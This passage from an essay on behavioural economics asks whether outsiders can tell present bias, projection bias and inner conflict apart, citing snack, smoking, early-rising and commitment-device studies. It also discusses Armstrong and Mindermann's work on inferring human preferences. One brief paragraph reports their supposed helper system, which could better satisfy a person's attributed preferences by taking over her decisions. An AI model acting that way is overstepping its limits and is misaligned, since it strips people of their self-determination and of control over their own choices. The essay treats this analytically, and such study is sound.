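The last column complicates this. The workers in the bottom row were full on both occasions, so they had no change in hunger to mispredict, yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to about 70 per cent. If the later preference is the true one, 26 per cent can't be the true figure for people who are full. Read and van Leeuwen don't attribute this rise to bad prediction either. They compare these workers to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, expecting their later selves to show self-control that they won't exercise now, which is much closer to present bias. Workers whose hunger had changed switched between healthy and unhealthy snacks only slightly more often than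 the others, about 40 per cent against 35.

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) studied 98 smokers in three groups. One group went without cigarettes for 12 hours and then held a lit cigarette without smoking it. Another smoked right up to the start of the first session. A third, for comparison, came only to the second session. The first two groups named the smallest sum they would accept to delay smoking by five minutes at the second session, when all of them would be craving a cigarette. At that session, the researchers unexpectedly let them name a new price. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Trouble Quitting?*, reports that nearly half of those who had been satisfied when they first named a price now asked for more, compared with only a quarter of those who had been craving.

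Weather lets researchers study projection bias outside the laboratory, where they can rarely observe how hungry people are. Krügel and Uhl describe a study by Conlin and colleagues (2007) of winter clothing ordered from catalogues. The colder it was on the day of the order, the more likely the buyer was to return the item. The usual explanation is that people who are cold overestimate how much they will want warm clothing later.

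A coat is a harder case than a snack, though, because its value depends on all the different days its owner will wear it. A buyer who returns it during a mild week may be projecting the mild weather onto the rest of the winter. So by the theory's own standard, a later choice is more reliable than an earlier one only if the person makes it in the state in which she will use the thing.

Loewenstein and his co-authors find that people with one chance to buy a durable good are as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one, while people with many chances tend to buy too much. A shopper who wrongly passes up a tent can go back for it next week, but a mistaken purchase is usually harder to undo.

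In another of the weather studies that Krügel and Uhl cite, Buchheim and Kolaska (2017) looked at advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema. People bought more tickets when the sun was shining, even though the weather on the day of purchase did not predict the weather on the night of the film.

### Did people mispredict or disapprove?

Krügel and Uhl accept that people behave this way but explain it differently. An office worker who is full may know that she will want a Mars bar at five o'clock and still order an apple, because she disapproves of that desire. Psychologists call it an "empathy gap" when people fail to imagine what they will want in another state. Krügel and Uhl call the office worker's case a "sympathy gap" because she can imagine the later desire but won't go along with it.

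The disagreement needn't be about anything unhealthy. In Krügel and Uhl's example, a woman can afford a handmade surfboard or a snowboard, but not both. In summer she orders the surfboard, although it will take months to make and she can't use it until the following summer. She knows she would buy the snowboard if she were choosing in winter. She has predicted her winter preferences correctly, but she ranks surfing higher now. Someone who orders a coat on a cold day and returns it on a warm one could also be changing her mind about how to spend a limited budget.

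Both explanations predict the same orders. The experimenters in the snack and smoking studies could have tested between them by offering people a way to make their first choice binding. A worker who only wanted to please her later self would have no reason to accept, while one who disapproved of her later self might. But the experimenters never made that offer, and the chance to choose again came as a surprise, so some workers may have ordered fruit because they thought they would be stuck with it. Many workers felt that they should take the snack they had first chosen until the experimenters reminded them that they could have any snack they wanted, perhaps because they felt committed or perhaps just out of politeness.

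Read and van Leeuwen ask how far people failed to predict their desires, and how far they were trying to impose their "better judgment" on a later self. They try to separate the two by comparing only the advance orders, so that the pull of a snack in front of someone can't affect the result. This deals with present bias, but it doesn't rule out disapproval of the later desire, because being full may change what people approve of as well as what they can imagine.

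Some details favour misprediction. The experimenters asked people to choose the snack they would want when it arrived, which sounds like a request for a forecast. Among workers ordering for a time when they would be full, 42 per cent of those who were hungry chose unhealthy snacks, compared with 26 per cent of those who were already full. It would be odd for a hungry person to disapprove of the apple she would want when full, though a full person might disapprove of the chocolate she would want when hungry. Krügel and Uhl could say that hungry people mind sweets less, whenever they are going to eat them. Still, the simpler explanation is that hungry people order too much because they can't imagine being full. Disapproval also seems an unlikely reason for buying cinema tickets when the sun is out.

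Krügel and Uhl's argument is stronger for the smokers. Sayette and colleagues also asked people how strong their urge to smoke would be at the second session. The satisfied smokers' predictions were not significantly worse than the craving smokers', but the satisfied smokers still asked for less money to wait. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the satisfied smokers understood the craving but did not agree with it.

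That is a fair reading, but a statistically insignificant result from 98 people in three groups doesn't show that the two groups predicted equally well. The finding also fits projection bias better than it first appears to, because Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people correctly foresee their future state and underestimate only how much it will change their tastes. A smoker may know that he will have a strong urge and still not appreciate what he would give to satisfy it. It is also hard to see what a smoker who disapproved of his craving would gain by making himself put up with it for five more minutes.

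Studies that asked people for predictions, and not just decisions, give clearer evidence of misprediction. In the working paper, Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler in which students looked at a coffee mug and wrote down the price they expected to sell it for once they owned it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University predicted $3.73 on average, but asked for $5.40 after they were given the mug. Another study asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later. Those who got a kidney later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one. Neither study involved a temptation that people might disapprove of or a later self they might want to control.

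Projection bias is real, and Krügel and Uhl don't deny it. They mainly want "to question its scope". Economists have used the bias to explain behavior ranging from everyday purchases to suicide, and Krügel and Uhl find this explanation least convincing for the choices people make most often.

### Can people keep making the same mistake?

Suppose a man who has just eaten orders a salad for the next day's lunch, and when the time comes he wishes he had ordered meat. A week later he does the same thing again. If projection bias explains this, he must again believe that he will want the salad, so he must have forgotten or ignored how last week's lunch turned out. Krügel and Uhl find this implausible in someone who is supposed to be otherwise rational. The same goes for a woman who orders a winter coat every time it gets cold and sends it back every time it gets warm.

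The trouble arises because projection bias consists entirely of false beliefs. Bushong (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics* that a person can't be aware of the bias, since otherwise she could correct for it. If the man remembers last week and orders the salad anyway, he is no longer mispredicting, because he knows he will want meat and has decided he should have salad. Present bias doesn't have this difficulty, because people can know they will be tempted and still give in.

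One reply is that people forget more than Krügel and Uhl allow. Read and van Leeuwen cite research showing that people partly reconstruct their past desires from their current ones, so a man who is full may remember yesterday's hunger as milder than it was. The Association for Psychological Science likewise attributes smokers' mistakes partly to their inability to remember how intense their cravings were. But this reply is limited because, as Krügel and Uhl point out, the man only has to remember that he didn't like getting the salad, not how hungry he felt.

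Loewenstein and colleagues argue that experience doesn't eliminate the bias. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of hunger, they say, yet the office workers' current hunger still affected their orders. This argument assumes that the workers mispredicted what they would want later, which Krügel and Uhl doubt.

An experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning avoids that problem. People had to buy an object from its owner on someone else's behalf, and had to guess how little the owner would take for it. They had five attempts, and after each one the experimenters told them whether they had bid too high or too low. They bid too low at first and gradually improved. When the experimenters switched to another object of about the same value, people started just as low and improved no faster. They had learned the price of one object without learning that owners get attached to their things. However,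 they were predicting other people's feelings and had ten attempts at most, whereas someone who orders lunch at work has years of practice at predicting his own.

The best reply, which Loewenstein and his co-authors put mostly in a footnote, is that people can know about a bias in general and still fall for it each time. A woman may know that she buys too much when she shops hungry, but in the shop, everything in her basket still looks like something she will want. This is why we have advice like "never shop on an empty stomach". People also know that they procrastinate, and go on doing it. So the man with the salad may remember that he often regrets ordering salad and still feel sure that he'll want one tomorrow.

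This is plausible, but in their formula Loewenstein and his co-authors assume that people are completely unaware of their inconsistency. They mention a "sophisticated" version without working it out. They also accept that people who make rules for themselves may avoid much of the harm, which leaves less for anyone else to correct. And a rule against shopping while hungry doesn't prove that a person mispredicts her desires. She might follow it because she knows exactly what she would buy when hungry and doesn't want it in the house.

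The reply works best when people face a choice rarely, or in circumstances that keep changing. Someone who books a summer holiday once a year can easily persuade herself that this summer will be cooler, and someone trying a first cigarette has no cravings to remember. The reply works less well for a snack ordered every week. If the woman in the canteen has ordered an apple every Monday for two years and swapped it for chocolate every Friday, she probably knows by now, when she orders the apple, that she will want chocolate on Friday.

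## How can the same choices justify opposite interventions?

Suppose the canteen manager wants to help the woman who orders an apple on Monday and takes chocolate on Friday. Present bias and projection bias both explain what she did, and so does the idea that she made no mistake but disagreed with herself. Each explanation implies different advice for the manager.

| Explanation | Monday | Friday | Her mistake | What she truly wants | What the manager should do |
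|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Apple | Chocolate | On Friday she gave the immediate pleasure too much weight | The apple | Hold her to her order |
| Projection bias | Apple | Chocolate | On Monday she was full and underestimated how much she would want chocolate | The chocolate | Let her change the order, or bring her chocolate |
| Intrapersonal conflict | Apple | Chocolate | None | Different things on different days | Nothing |

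The manager can observe only what she chose on Monday and on Friday, and those choices are the same in every row.

She ends up with chocolate whether the explanation is projection bias or conflict, but the explanation matters if she tries to bind herself. Suppose she asks the manager on Monday to refuse her chocolate on Friday. If she has projection bias, he should turn her down, because she is asking while she is full and can't imagine being hungry. If she has present bias, he should agree, and he might offer the same service to people who haven't asked. If she is in conflict, her request is part of what Krügel and Uhl call self-management, and the manager has no error to correct.

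### Why the cause is hard to observe

Present bias depends on how soon the snack is coming, while projection bias depends on how hungry the woman is. But as Krügel and Uhl point out, nobody's state can change without time passing. Between Monday and Friday, she became hungry and the snack became immediate. If she always orders after lunch and always eats at four, both changes happen every week, and the manager can't separate their effects however many receipts he collects.

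Experimenters can do better, because they control when people choose and what state they are in. Read and van Leeuwen did this with hunger and found signs of both biases among the same office workers. In Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of about 0.83. They also chose 4 to 12 per cent fewer when asked just after a batch of work than when asked before it, as if they projected their weariness onto other days.

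This is worse for the manager than having to pick one bias. If the woman has both biases, she underrated the chocolate on Monday and its after-effects on Friday. Neither choice is then a reliable guide to what she truly wants, so he would have to work out what she would have chosen without either mistake.

O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that economists sometimes blame present bias for behaviour that has another cause. Their example is people who keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are better value. These people may know that they can't be trusted with a large packet at home. Or they may wrongly predict every time that they won't want much.

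The canteen example also assumes that the woman learned nothing between Monday and Friday, which the manager can't observe either. If people do learn something in between, they can reverse their choices without being biased, as Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*. Across all the groups in the Amsterdam snack experiment, about 50 per cent of workers ordered something healthy, but only about 20 per cent took it. Strack and Taubinsky reproduce these figures with imaginary workers who have no bias. On the day, each worker has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Workers who don't know in advance how they will feel should order the healthy snack, since a 20 per cent chance of gaining 5 outweighs an 80 per cent chance of losing 1. Suppose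 38 per cent of workers don't know and the rest do. Then about half order the healthy snack (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2), but only a fifth want it on the day, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

The story is contrived, since few people order fruit in case they feel gorged next week. But Strack and Taubinsky prove that the problem is general. When someone chooses between two snacks, an observer can rule out that she is unbiased and responding to news only if she orders one snack and then prefers the other every time. They know of no experiment of this type with that result. A woman who swapped her apple for chocolate every Friday for two years would meet the condition, so she probably isn't just responding to news. But the cause could still be present bias, inner conflict or, if she never learns, projection bias.

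Strack and Taubinsky also invent data, close to those of a real experiment, on how people divide a job between two dates. People plan to do half on each date, but on the first date they do only 45 per cent on average. The same data give a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what one assumes about what people learned after making the plan and how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. Someone with a β of 0.15 cares about little except the present, while someone with a β of 8.17 cares far more about the future. A government that used β to set a tax on chocolate would tax it heavily if β were 0.15 and subsidise it if β were 8.17.

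### From two biases to "almost any" intervention

Krügel and Uhl move quickly from the two theories of bias to their conclusion. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. When a person plans one thing and does another, economists have one theory on which the plan was the mistake and another on which the later choice was.
2. An outsider usually can't tell which theory is right.
3. If the person has only one true preference, one of the two choices must have been a mistake, so there is something to correct.
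4. An outsider who dislikes either choice can therefore cite a theory on which correcting it serves the person.

The assumption of a unitary decision maker comes in at the third step. Without it, a manager who can't tell which choice was the mistake would have to consider that perhaps neither was. A manager who makes the assumption is sure that something needs fixing and only has to decide what. Krügel and Uhl suspect that managers often decide this on ideological grounds.

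The word "justifiable" is a problem, though, because the two interventions can't both be right. If the woman has present bias, holding her to the apple serves her and bringing her chocolate doesn't. An outsider can make a respectable case for either, but if he can't tell which case is sound, he hasn't justified either intervention. So the argument works best as a complaint about standards of proof. Economists can justify almost any intervention if they may diagnose a bias whenever a person's choices are compatible with it, but very few if they need evidence against the alternatives. Krügel and Uhl want restraint, so they would presumably accept this version.

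### Any preference fits any behaviour

Krügel and Uhl consider only two kinds of error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer if people might make any kind of error. They wrote for computer scientists who want programs to learn people's goals by watching them, but their result applies to human observers too.

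"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person in two parts. The "reward function" R is what she wants, written as a score for each action in each situation. The "planner" p turns what she wants into what she does, and it includes all her reasoning, good and bad. Her behaviour across all situations is her "policy" π. The paper proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. So whatever a person does, and whatever you claim she wants, some pattern of error would explain how wanting that led her to act as she does.

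Suppose there are only two options and the woman takes the chocolate. Here are three descriptions of her:

- She wants the chocolate, and she picks what she wants.
- She wants the apple, and she always picks the opposite of what she wants.
- She takes the chocolate regardless of what she wants.

All three predict the same choice. The last one also proves the theorem, because a planner that ignores the person's wants is compatible with any wants.

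Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, but the result is important because more observation can't resolve the ambiguity. They assume that the observer already knows what the woman would do in every possible situation, whether the chocolate is in view, hidden, taxed or free, and her behaviour still fits every possible set of wants.

Present bias and projection bias can explain the same choices. A woman with present bias who wants the apple will order it in advance, then give in to temptation at the counter and take chocolate. A woman with projection bias who wants the chocolate will do the same, because she orders when she is full and doesn't anticipate what she will want when she is hungry.

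Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't rule out the one in which the woman always does the opposite of what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description. If we take the most sensible account of the woman, reverse all her wants, and have her plan for the opposite of whatever she wants, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour. It is hardly any longer, since it only adds two minus signs. The shortest accounts tend to be empty ones, such as that she wants nothing and just does what she does. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, but they support this with examples rather than a proof. Their results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language.

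The competing accounts can both be plausible. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely combination could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win because of the cards. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and expects to lose because of his confidence. Either of these opposite preferences would make her call reasonable. We could learn more by seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would already be assuming a great deal about how people work.

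Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible reasoning that we bring to our observations rather than derive from them. They compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Most people share many of these assumptions, which is why nobody thinks the man on the damaged bridge wants to fall into the water. But people don't share an assumption about whether what someone wants on Monday or what they want on Friday is their true preference.

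The theorem is just as much a problem for people who oppose intervening. An economist who concludes from a purchase that the woman wanted chocolate is assuming that she is good at getting what she wants. Krügel and Uhl's account, in which her wants changed and she chose well both times, is also only one of many combinations of a planner and a set of wants that fit her choices. Her choices can't show that she made no mistake, so a default of leaving her alone would need a different justification.

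Economists have a similar result that doesn't require such strange minds. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider people who have to finish a task by a deadline and find it more inconvenient on some days than others. They assume everyone discounts by the usual formula with β and δ. If people become steadily more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, their behaviour fits any β and any δ, given a suitable spread of daily inconvenience. In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other has a β of 0.8 and a somewhat different spread of daily inconvenience. On any given day, if they haven't paid yet, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. So someone who pays at the last minute may have been procrastinating or waiting for a convenient day.

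### How far "almost any" reaches

The theorem covers every preference one could invent, but Krügel and Uhl are talking about what economists can justify with two established theories. In that context, "almost any" is an exaggeration. If an outsider has to appeal to something the woman actually chose, he can give her the apple or the chocolate, but not boiled cabbage, which she never wants. And if another woman orders chocolate on Monday and still wants it on Friday, he has no rival choice of hers to enforce.

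An outsider can justify a wider range of interventions when people choose amounts. Suppose a man plans to save 10 per cent of his income but saves only 3 per cent. If the outsider attributes one of these figures to bias, he can defend the other. If he attributes both to bias, he can reject both and argue for 6 per cent, or perhaps 15.

Idealised preferences, like the ones Thaler and Sunstein appeal to, give the outsider even more room. Nobody has observed what the woman would choose with perfect knowledge and willpower, and she might then want neither snack. If the outsider is free to describe her idealised preferences as he likes, he can again argue for cabbage.

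In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that cares only about satisfying the preferences it attributes to someone. If that person is less than fully rational, the helper can satisfy those preferences better by taking over her decisions. They note that their mathematics does not account for self-determination. Since hardly anyone is fully rational, such a helper would have a reason to interfere with nearly everyone.

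Two ordinary principles still limit what the manager may do when he doesn't know which bias the woman has. One is that whoever wants to interfere must justify it. Krügel and Uhl rely on this when they propose intrapersonal conflict as the default explanation until someone has met the burden of proof. The other is that an intervention should be in proportion to what is at stake, including what happens if the diagnosis is wrong. With the invented numbers from the two models, she loses 1 unit if she has present bias and he lets her have chocolate (5 − 4), and 3 if she has projection bias and he holds her to the apple (10 − 7). If the units are comparable, and he is sure that she has one bias or the other, he should enforce the order only if he thinks present bias is more than three times as likely. With different numbers, for instance if she were diabetic, he might reach the opposite answer.

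### Would better data settle it?

Defenders of these theories reply that economists can't pick whatever bias suits them. O'Donoghue and Rabin call present bias a "disciplined" improvement on the older models, partly because economists have to estimate β and δ from several types of choice. One study they cite combines households' credit-card borrowing, which depends heavily on β, with their retirement savings, which depend mostly on δ. Another combines how hard unemployed people look for work with the lowest wage they will accept. In each study, the model fails if no single pair of values fits both types of choice.

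This reply works well for the two biases. Even the Amsterdam snack experiment produced results that neither bias can explain alone.

Strack and Taubinsky accept that researchers can measure β under special conditions. Roughly, people's choices must involve something whose value to them doesn't change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. They think Augenblick and Rabin's experiment plausibly meets this condition. Heidhues and Strack find that it helps to ask people every day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task. In their example, researchers learn almost nothing about β from five days of answers, but can estimate it precisely from twenty days if they already know δ. Researchers can still get biased estimates by assuming that people foresee their own present bias equally well for money and for work, as Cerrone and her co-authors found in an experimental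 study accepted for publication in 2026.

A canteen will never have data like these, and a pension fund rarely will. Even if the manager did, and knew that the woman's β was exactly 0.83, he would know only how she weighs the present against the future, not whether the extra weight on the present is a mistake or part of what she wants. People who disagree about that can use the same formula with the same β and predict the same choices. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares this with physics. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever favour one of them, and we can use either to make predictions. But it matters which view of the woman's preferences the manager takes, because he has to decide whether to hand over the chocolate.

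O'Donoghue and Rabin write that there is "no agreed-upon welfare criterion" and don't claim that the data determine one. They argue for the long-run criterion on separate grounds and expect it to prevail eventually. They ask economists to be explicit about how they assess welfare and check whether their conclusions hold under other assumptions. This advice is sensible, but it helps more with the film coupon, where the criteria agree, than with the apple and the chocolate, where they don't.

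### Isaiah Berlin and the "real" self

Philosophers worried about arguments of this kind long before behavioural economics existed. The best-known warning comes from Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in 1958. Berlin distinguishes negative liberty, which is not being interfered with by others, from positive liberty, which is being your own master. He thinks the metaphor of self-mastery is harmless at first, but it suggests one self that rules and another that has to obey. People identify the ruling self with reason, or with the self that "aims at what will satisfy it in the long run". Then somebody else claims to know what this "real" self wants, and feels entitled to ignore what the actual person wants.

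Berlin accepts that it is sometimes right to coerce people for their own good. He objects when the coercer claims that they aren't being coerced at all, because their real selves have chosen it, and he calls this a "monstrous impersonation". The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* explains the difference with fluoride. A government that adds fluoride to drinking water to protect people's teeth, whether or not they want it, is being paternalistic. It would be guilty of the impersonation only if it told the objectors that, deep down, they had chosen the fluoride.

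Berlin writes that if someone tinkers enough with the definition of a person, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes". Krügel and Uhl could say the same of a true preference. In both cases, an idea that used to protect people from interference becomes a reason for interfering. Berlin adds that negative liberty can be manipulated too, since one can always decide that the self to leave alone is the "real" one.

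Berlin's real self may be something the person has never heard of, and he feared that it could be expanded to mean a class, a church or a nation. The woman in the canteen, by contrast, knows she wanted an apple, because she ordered one. A manager who holds her to it may be wrong, but he hasn't invented the wish. Planners come closer to impersonation when they treat what an idealised version of her would choose as what she wants now.

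The two arguments also rest on different evidence. Berlin's argument is historical, as the Open University course stresses. He thinks oppressors have abused positive liberty more than negative liberty, but not that this was inevitable. Krügel and Uhl's objection is about what anyone can infer from choices, so it applies equally to well-meaning economists in a country with no history of tyranny.

As a result, an answer to one objection may not answer the other. A government could satisfy Berlin by admitting that compulsory pensions restrict people's freedom and arguing that the restriction is worth it. In a 1962 interview, reproduced by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, he accepted that there can be good reasons to curtail freedom, but insisted that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". Krügel and Uhl would still ask how the government could tell that people truly prefer to save.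 An economist who somehow proved that the woman truly prefers the apple would answer Krügel and Uhl, but Berlin would still object if the economist took the chocolate away and told her that nobody was stopping her from doing what she wanted.

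## Can an outsider find out which preference a person stands by?

On Monday, before the woman orders, the canteen manager could tell her that he will come round again on Friday and let her change her mind, unless she would rather he didn't. If she gives up the second chance, she presumably expects to want chocolate on Friday but still thinks she should have the apple. Krügel and Uhl think researchers need a test of this kind to distinguish people who mispredict their later preferences from people who foresee those preferences and disagree with them.

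Nobody made such an offer to the office workers in Amsterdam or to the smokers. Uhl (2011), in *Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap*, compares this to watching Ulysses jump overboard when he hears the Sirens. If we don't know whether the ship had a mast, we can't tell whether he underestimated the Sirens or had nothing to tie himself to.

### What each answer would show

Suppose the woman orders the apple, keeps her second chance, and takes chocolate on Friday. This looks like misprediction, because she knew the manager would ask again and saw no need to stop him. If she instead gives up the second chance, and on Friday wishes she had chocolate, she probably foresaw her later preference and disapproved of it, which projection bias can't explain.

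If she gives up the second chance and still wants the apple on Friday, we learn less. She may have been too cautious, or making the promise may have helped her keep it.

She could also have kept her second chance for other reasons. Perhaps she thought she might be ill on Friday and want soup. Or she may have known she would want chocolate and been happy to let her later self decide, in which case she lost nothing by ordering an apple on Monday. To rule this out, the manager has to give Monday's order some chance of counting no matter what she says about Friday.

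A woman who knows she has present bias would also give up her second chance to choose a snack, so giving it up doesn't prove that her full self and her hungry self disagree. Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking her to choose once when she is full and once when she is hungry, both times well before the snack arrives. Neither choice is then about an immediate snack, so present bias gives her no reason to change her mind. If she still changes it, the cause is her hunger or something she learned in between.

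### Choosing when to get up, at 5.30 in the morning

Uhl ran a test like this in early 2011 with students at the university in Jena, Germany. He invited 170 of them to two short online sessions a week apart, and then to the laboratory a week later to collect their pay. They could come at any time between 6 and 9 a.m., which he divided into twelve slots of 15 minutes. The first slot paid €16.90, and each later one paid 80 cents less, down to €8.10.

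The students chose a slot in both online sessions. Half of them logged in first between 10.30 and 11 a.m., when they were presumably rested, and a week later between 5.30 and 6 a.m., when they were presumably sleepy. The other half did the sessions in the opposite order.

Before making their first choice, the students learned that they would choose again in a second session, and when it would take place. A random draw from ten virtual balls would then decide which choice counted. Each student could assign eight balls to the first choice and two to the second, or the reverse. Uhl calls favoring the first choice "self-commitment" and favoring the second "self-liberation", though the students never saw these names. Since each choice had at least a one-in-five chance of counting, they had a reason to answer honestly both times. Even the second choice came a week before anyone had to get up for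 the laboratory, so present bias should have made little difference.

Of the 115 students who finished, 52 per cent of those first asked when rested committed themselves, compared with 62 per cent of those first asked when sleepy. The table shows the average slot they chose, where 1 is the earliest.

| First asked when | Committed to first choice | Students | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
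| Rested | No | 31 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Rested | Yes | 34 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Sleepy | No | 19 | 2.37 | 1.84 |
| Sleepy | Yes | 31 | not reported | not reported |

The students who might have mispredicted are those who didn't commit. If rested people underestimate how much they will value sleep, the 31 in the first row should have named an early slot at first and a later one at 5.30 a.m., but the slots they named hardly changed. The 19 in the third row, however, named later slots when they were sleepy than when they were rested (p = 0.04, in a one-sided test). They could have protected the choice they made when sleepy and didn't, so Uhl concludes that they failed to foresee how much keener they would be to earn the money once they were awake.

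When Uhl gave people the option that earlier experiments had lacked, he still found that predictions erred in one direction. This suggests that disagreement does not explain all of the earlier results.

The finding is fragile, though. The average change was about half a slot, which is eight minutes of sleep and 42 cents. Uhl doesn't report how many students changed their choice, but his test statistic and p-value match only four of the 19 changing, all to an earlier slot. If people who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, all four will go earlier one time in sixteen, or about 6 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

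The lack of change among the rested students isn't strong evidence either. In every group for which Uhl gives figures, the median student picked the earliest slot both times. Uhl offered the most money for 6 a.m., and many students evidently wanted it however tired they were. The rested students who committed themselves also changed little. If being sleepy barely altered what these students wanted, the rested ones had little change to mispredict or disapprove of.

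Uhl finds that, among students first asked when rested, those who committed named earlier slots than those who didn't (1.82 against 2.77, p = 0.047). He takes this to mean that they understood the offer and used it to protect ambitious plans. He also suggests that choosing to commit may have worked like a resolution and kept their second choices consistent with their first. That could be true, but they may also have been early risers who would have chosen the same slots anyway.

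The two groups also had different dropout rates. Students in the sleepy-first group learned about the 5.30 session before they had done anything, and 26 of the 85 left before it took place. In the other group, only 7 of 85 left before the first session. By the end, the sleepy-first group had lost 35 students and the other group 20. Those who most hated early mornings probably left, so Uhl warns against comparing the slots chosen by the two groups. The 19 students in the third row are at least compared with themselves, but they were all willing to log in before six in the morning for a modest fee.

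### Two planners who disagree

Krügel and Uhl later ran a field experiment on early rising. They described it in a working paper, *Choices with Delayed Consequences* (2016), and in a conference paper, *Pleasing or Fighting Future Tastes?* (2017). The journal version is *Is only one of my selves authentic?* (2023).

Krügel and Uhl again offered people a commitment option, which they describe as "a judgment, which one planning self imposed on another planning self". A rested person who used it was overruling the plan she would make, when tired, for the same morning, rather than guarding against the moment the alarm went off. They report that rested and unrested selves disagreed about how much early-morning sleep was worth, and that the passage of time couldn't explain this. In the working paper, they conclude that people are unwilling to neglect what they want at the time of deciding.

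This is better evidence of inner conflict than the 2011 experiment, which found little difference between what people wanted when rested and when sleepy. It also contradicts an assumption behind projection bias, that people who choose in advance only want to please their later selves, because at least some people in this experiment had other aims.

But it is one experiment, and Krügel and Uhl call for more in other situations. Early rising is also a favourable case for them, because adults have been tired on thousands of mornings and should know how it feels.

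### Does choosing commitment reveal a true preference?

The test might do more than detect a conflict. If the woman asks the manager not to offer her chocolate on Friday, she may have told him which of her two preferences is the true one.

The philosopher Jon Elster defended a similar view in a 1985 review of Schelling's work, which Uhl quotes. Elster observed that a sober man hides the bottle from his drunken self, but the drunk doesn't try to deceive the sober man in return. He concluded that the authentic self is the one that can plan against the other. Uhl thinks his own results suggest the same, because the sleepy students seemed worse at anticipating their rested selves than the rested students were at anticipating their sleepy selves.

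His own figures make this doubtful. Of the students first asked when sleepy, 62 per cent chose to bind their rested selves, at least as large a share as among those first asked when rested. If the ability to bind another self makes a self authentic, the students' sleepy selves are authentic too. People also bind their calmer selves outside the laboratory. A man who has his new girlfriend's name tattooed on his arm makes it harder for a less infatuated self to forget her, but few of his friends will think the tattoo shows what he really wants.

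The test also gives only one side the chance to sign. If the manager offered on Friday to tear up Monday's agreement, the woman might well accept. Her request on Monday shows that she meant her order and had some idea of what she would want later, but he needs a further reason to give Monday's self the authority to decide.

People can also commit themselves by mistake. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Each made a savings plan for a coming expense such as school fees or house repairs, with a target, a date and regular instalments. A bank then offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that made the plan binding. Clients who missed their instalments would pay a penalty of their own choosing to charity.

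About 27 per cent of those who got the offer accepted it. The offer raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos (about $10), compared with people who had only the plan and an ordinary account. But 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of those who defaulted did so immediately after opening the account, so they had paid for a commitment that did them little good.

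Bad luck, such as illness or lost work, doesn't easily explain this pattern. One would expect it to cause defaults throughout the life of the plan, but most clients either stopped after the opening deposit or finished. John suspects that many knew they needed some help to save but underestimated how much, and so set the penalty too low to overcome their self-control problems.

John's other results are worse for the commitment test. Among people whose choices were equally inconsistent over time, those more aware of this inconsistency were *less* likely to open the account. When they did open it, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. It seems that those who understood themselves best could see that a weak commitment wouldn't hold them. If the woman in the canteen refused the lock, the manager would conclude that she couldn't foresee her later desire, but she may have refused because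 she foresaw it and realised the lock wouldn't stop her.

John finds a similar problem in other studies. In one, 11 per cent of smokers accepted a contract under which they would lose their savings if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and 66 per cent of those who accepted failed it. The offer still raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points. But the failures are hard to interpret, because a man who signs and then smokes loses his money whether he truly wished to quit and was too weak to do it, or decided after four months that quitting wasn't worth it.

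Others may sign without having much of a plan to protect. In a gym attendance study reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts committing them to go more often. Many accepted, and exercise increased significantly. But some people accepted both a contract to exercise more and a contract to exercise less. Some of them probably hadn't thought it through, or tend to say yes when a researcher offers them something, so signing may not show which plan they stand by.

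This also makes Uhl's figures harder to interpret. He required everyone to pick one of the two options and charged nothing for either, so a student with no opinion still had to choose. If all the students had tossed a coin, about half would have committed themselves, and about half of those first asked when rested did. The difference in their chosen slots suggests that they weren't all choosing at random, but some could have been.

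Charging people for a choice helps to weed out casual answers. John cites an experiment in which people could make their payments depend on passing an alcohol test. 49 per cent chose this when it was free, and 32 per cent still did when it cost them money. Someone who gives up money to be held to sobriety very probably means it, but she can still be wrong about whether the arrangement will work. *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?* (Avery, Giuntella and Jiao, 2019) tested incentives and commitment devices for better sleep on college students and found signs that the students both anticipated their self-control problems and were overconfident.

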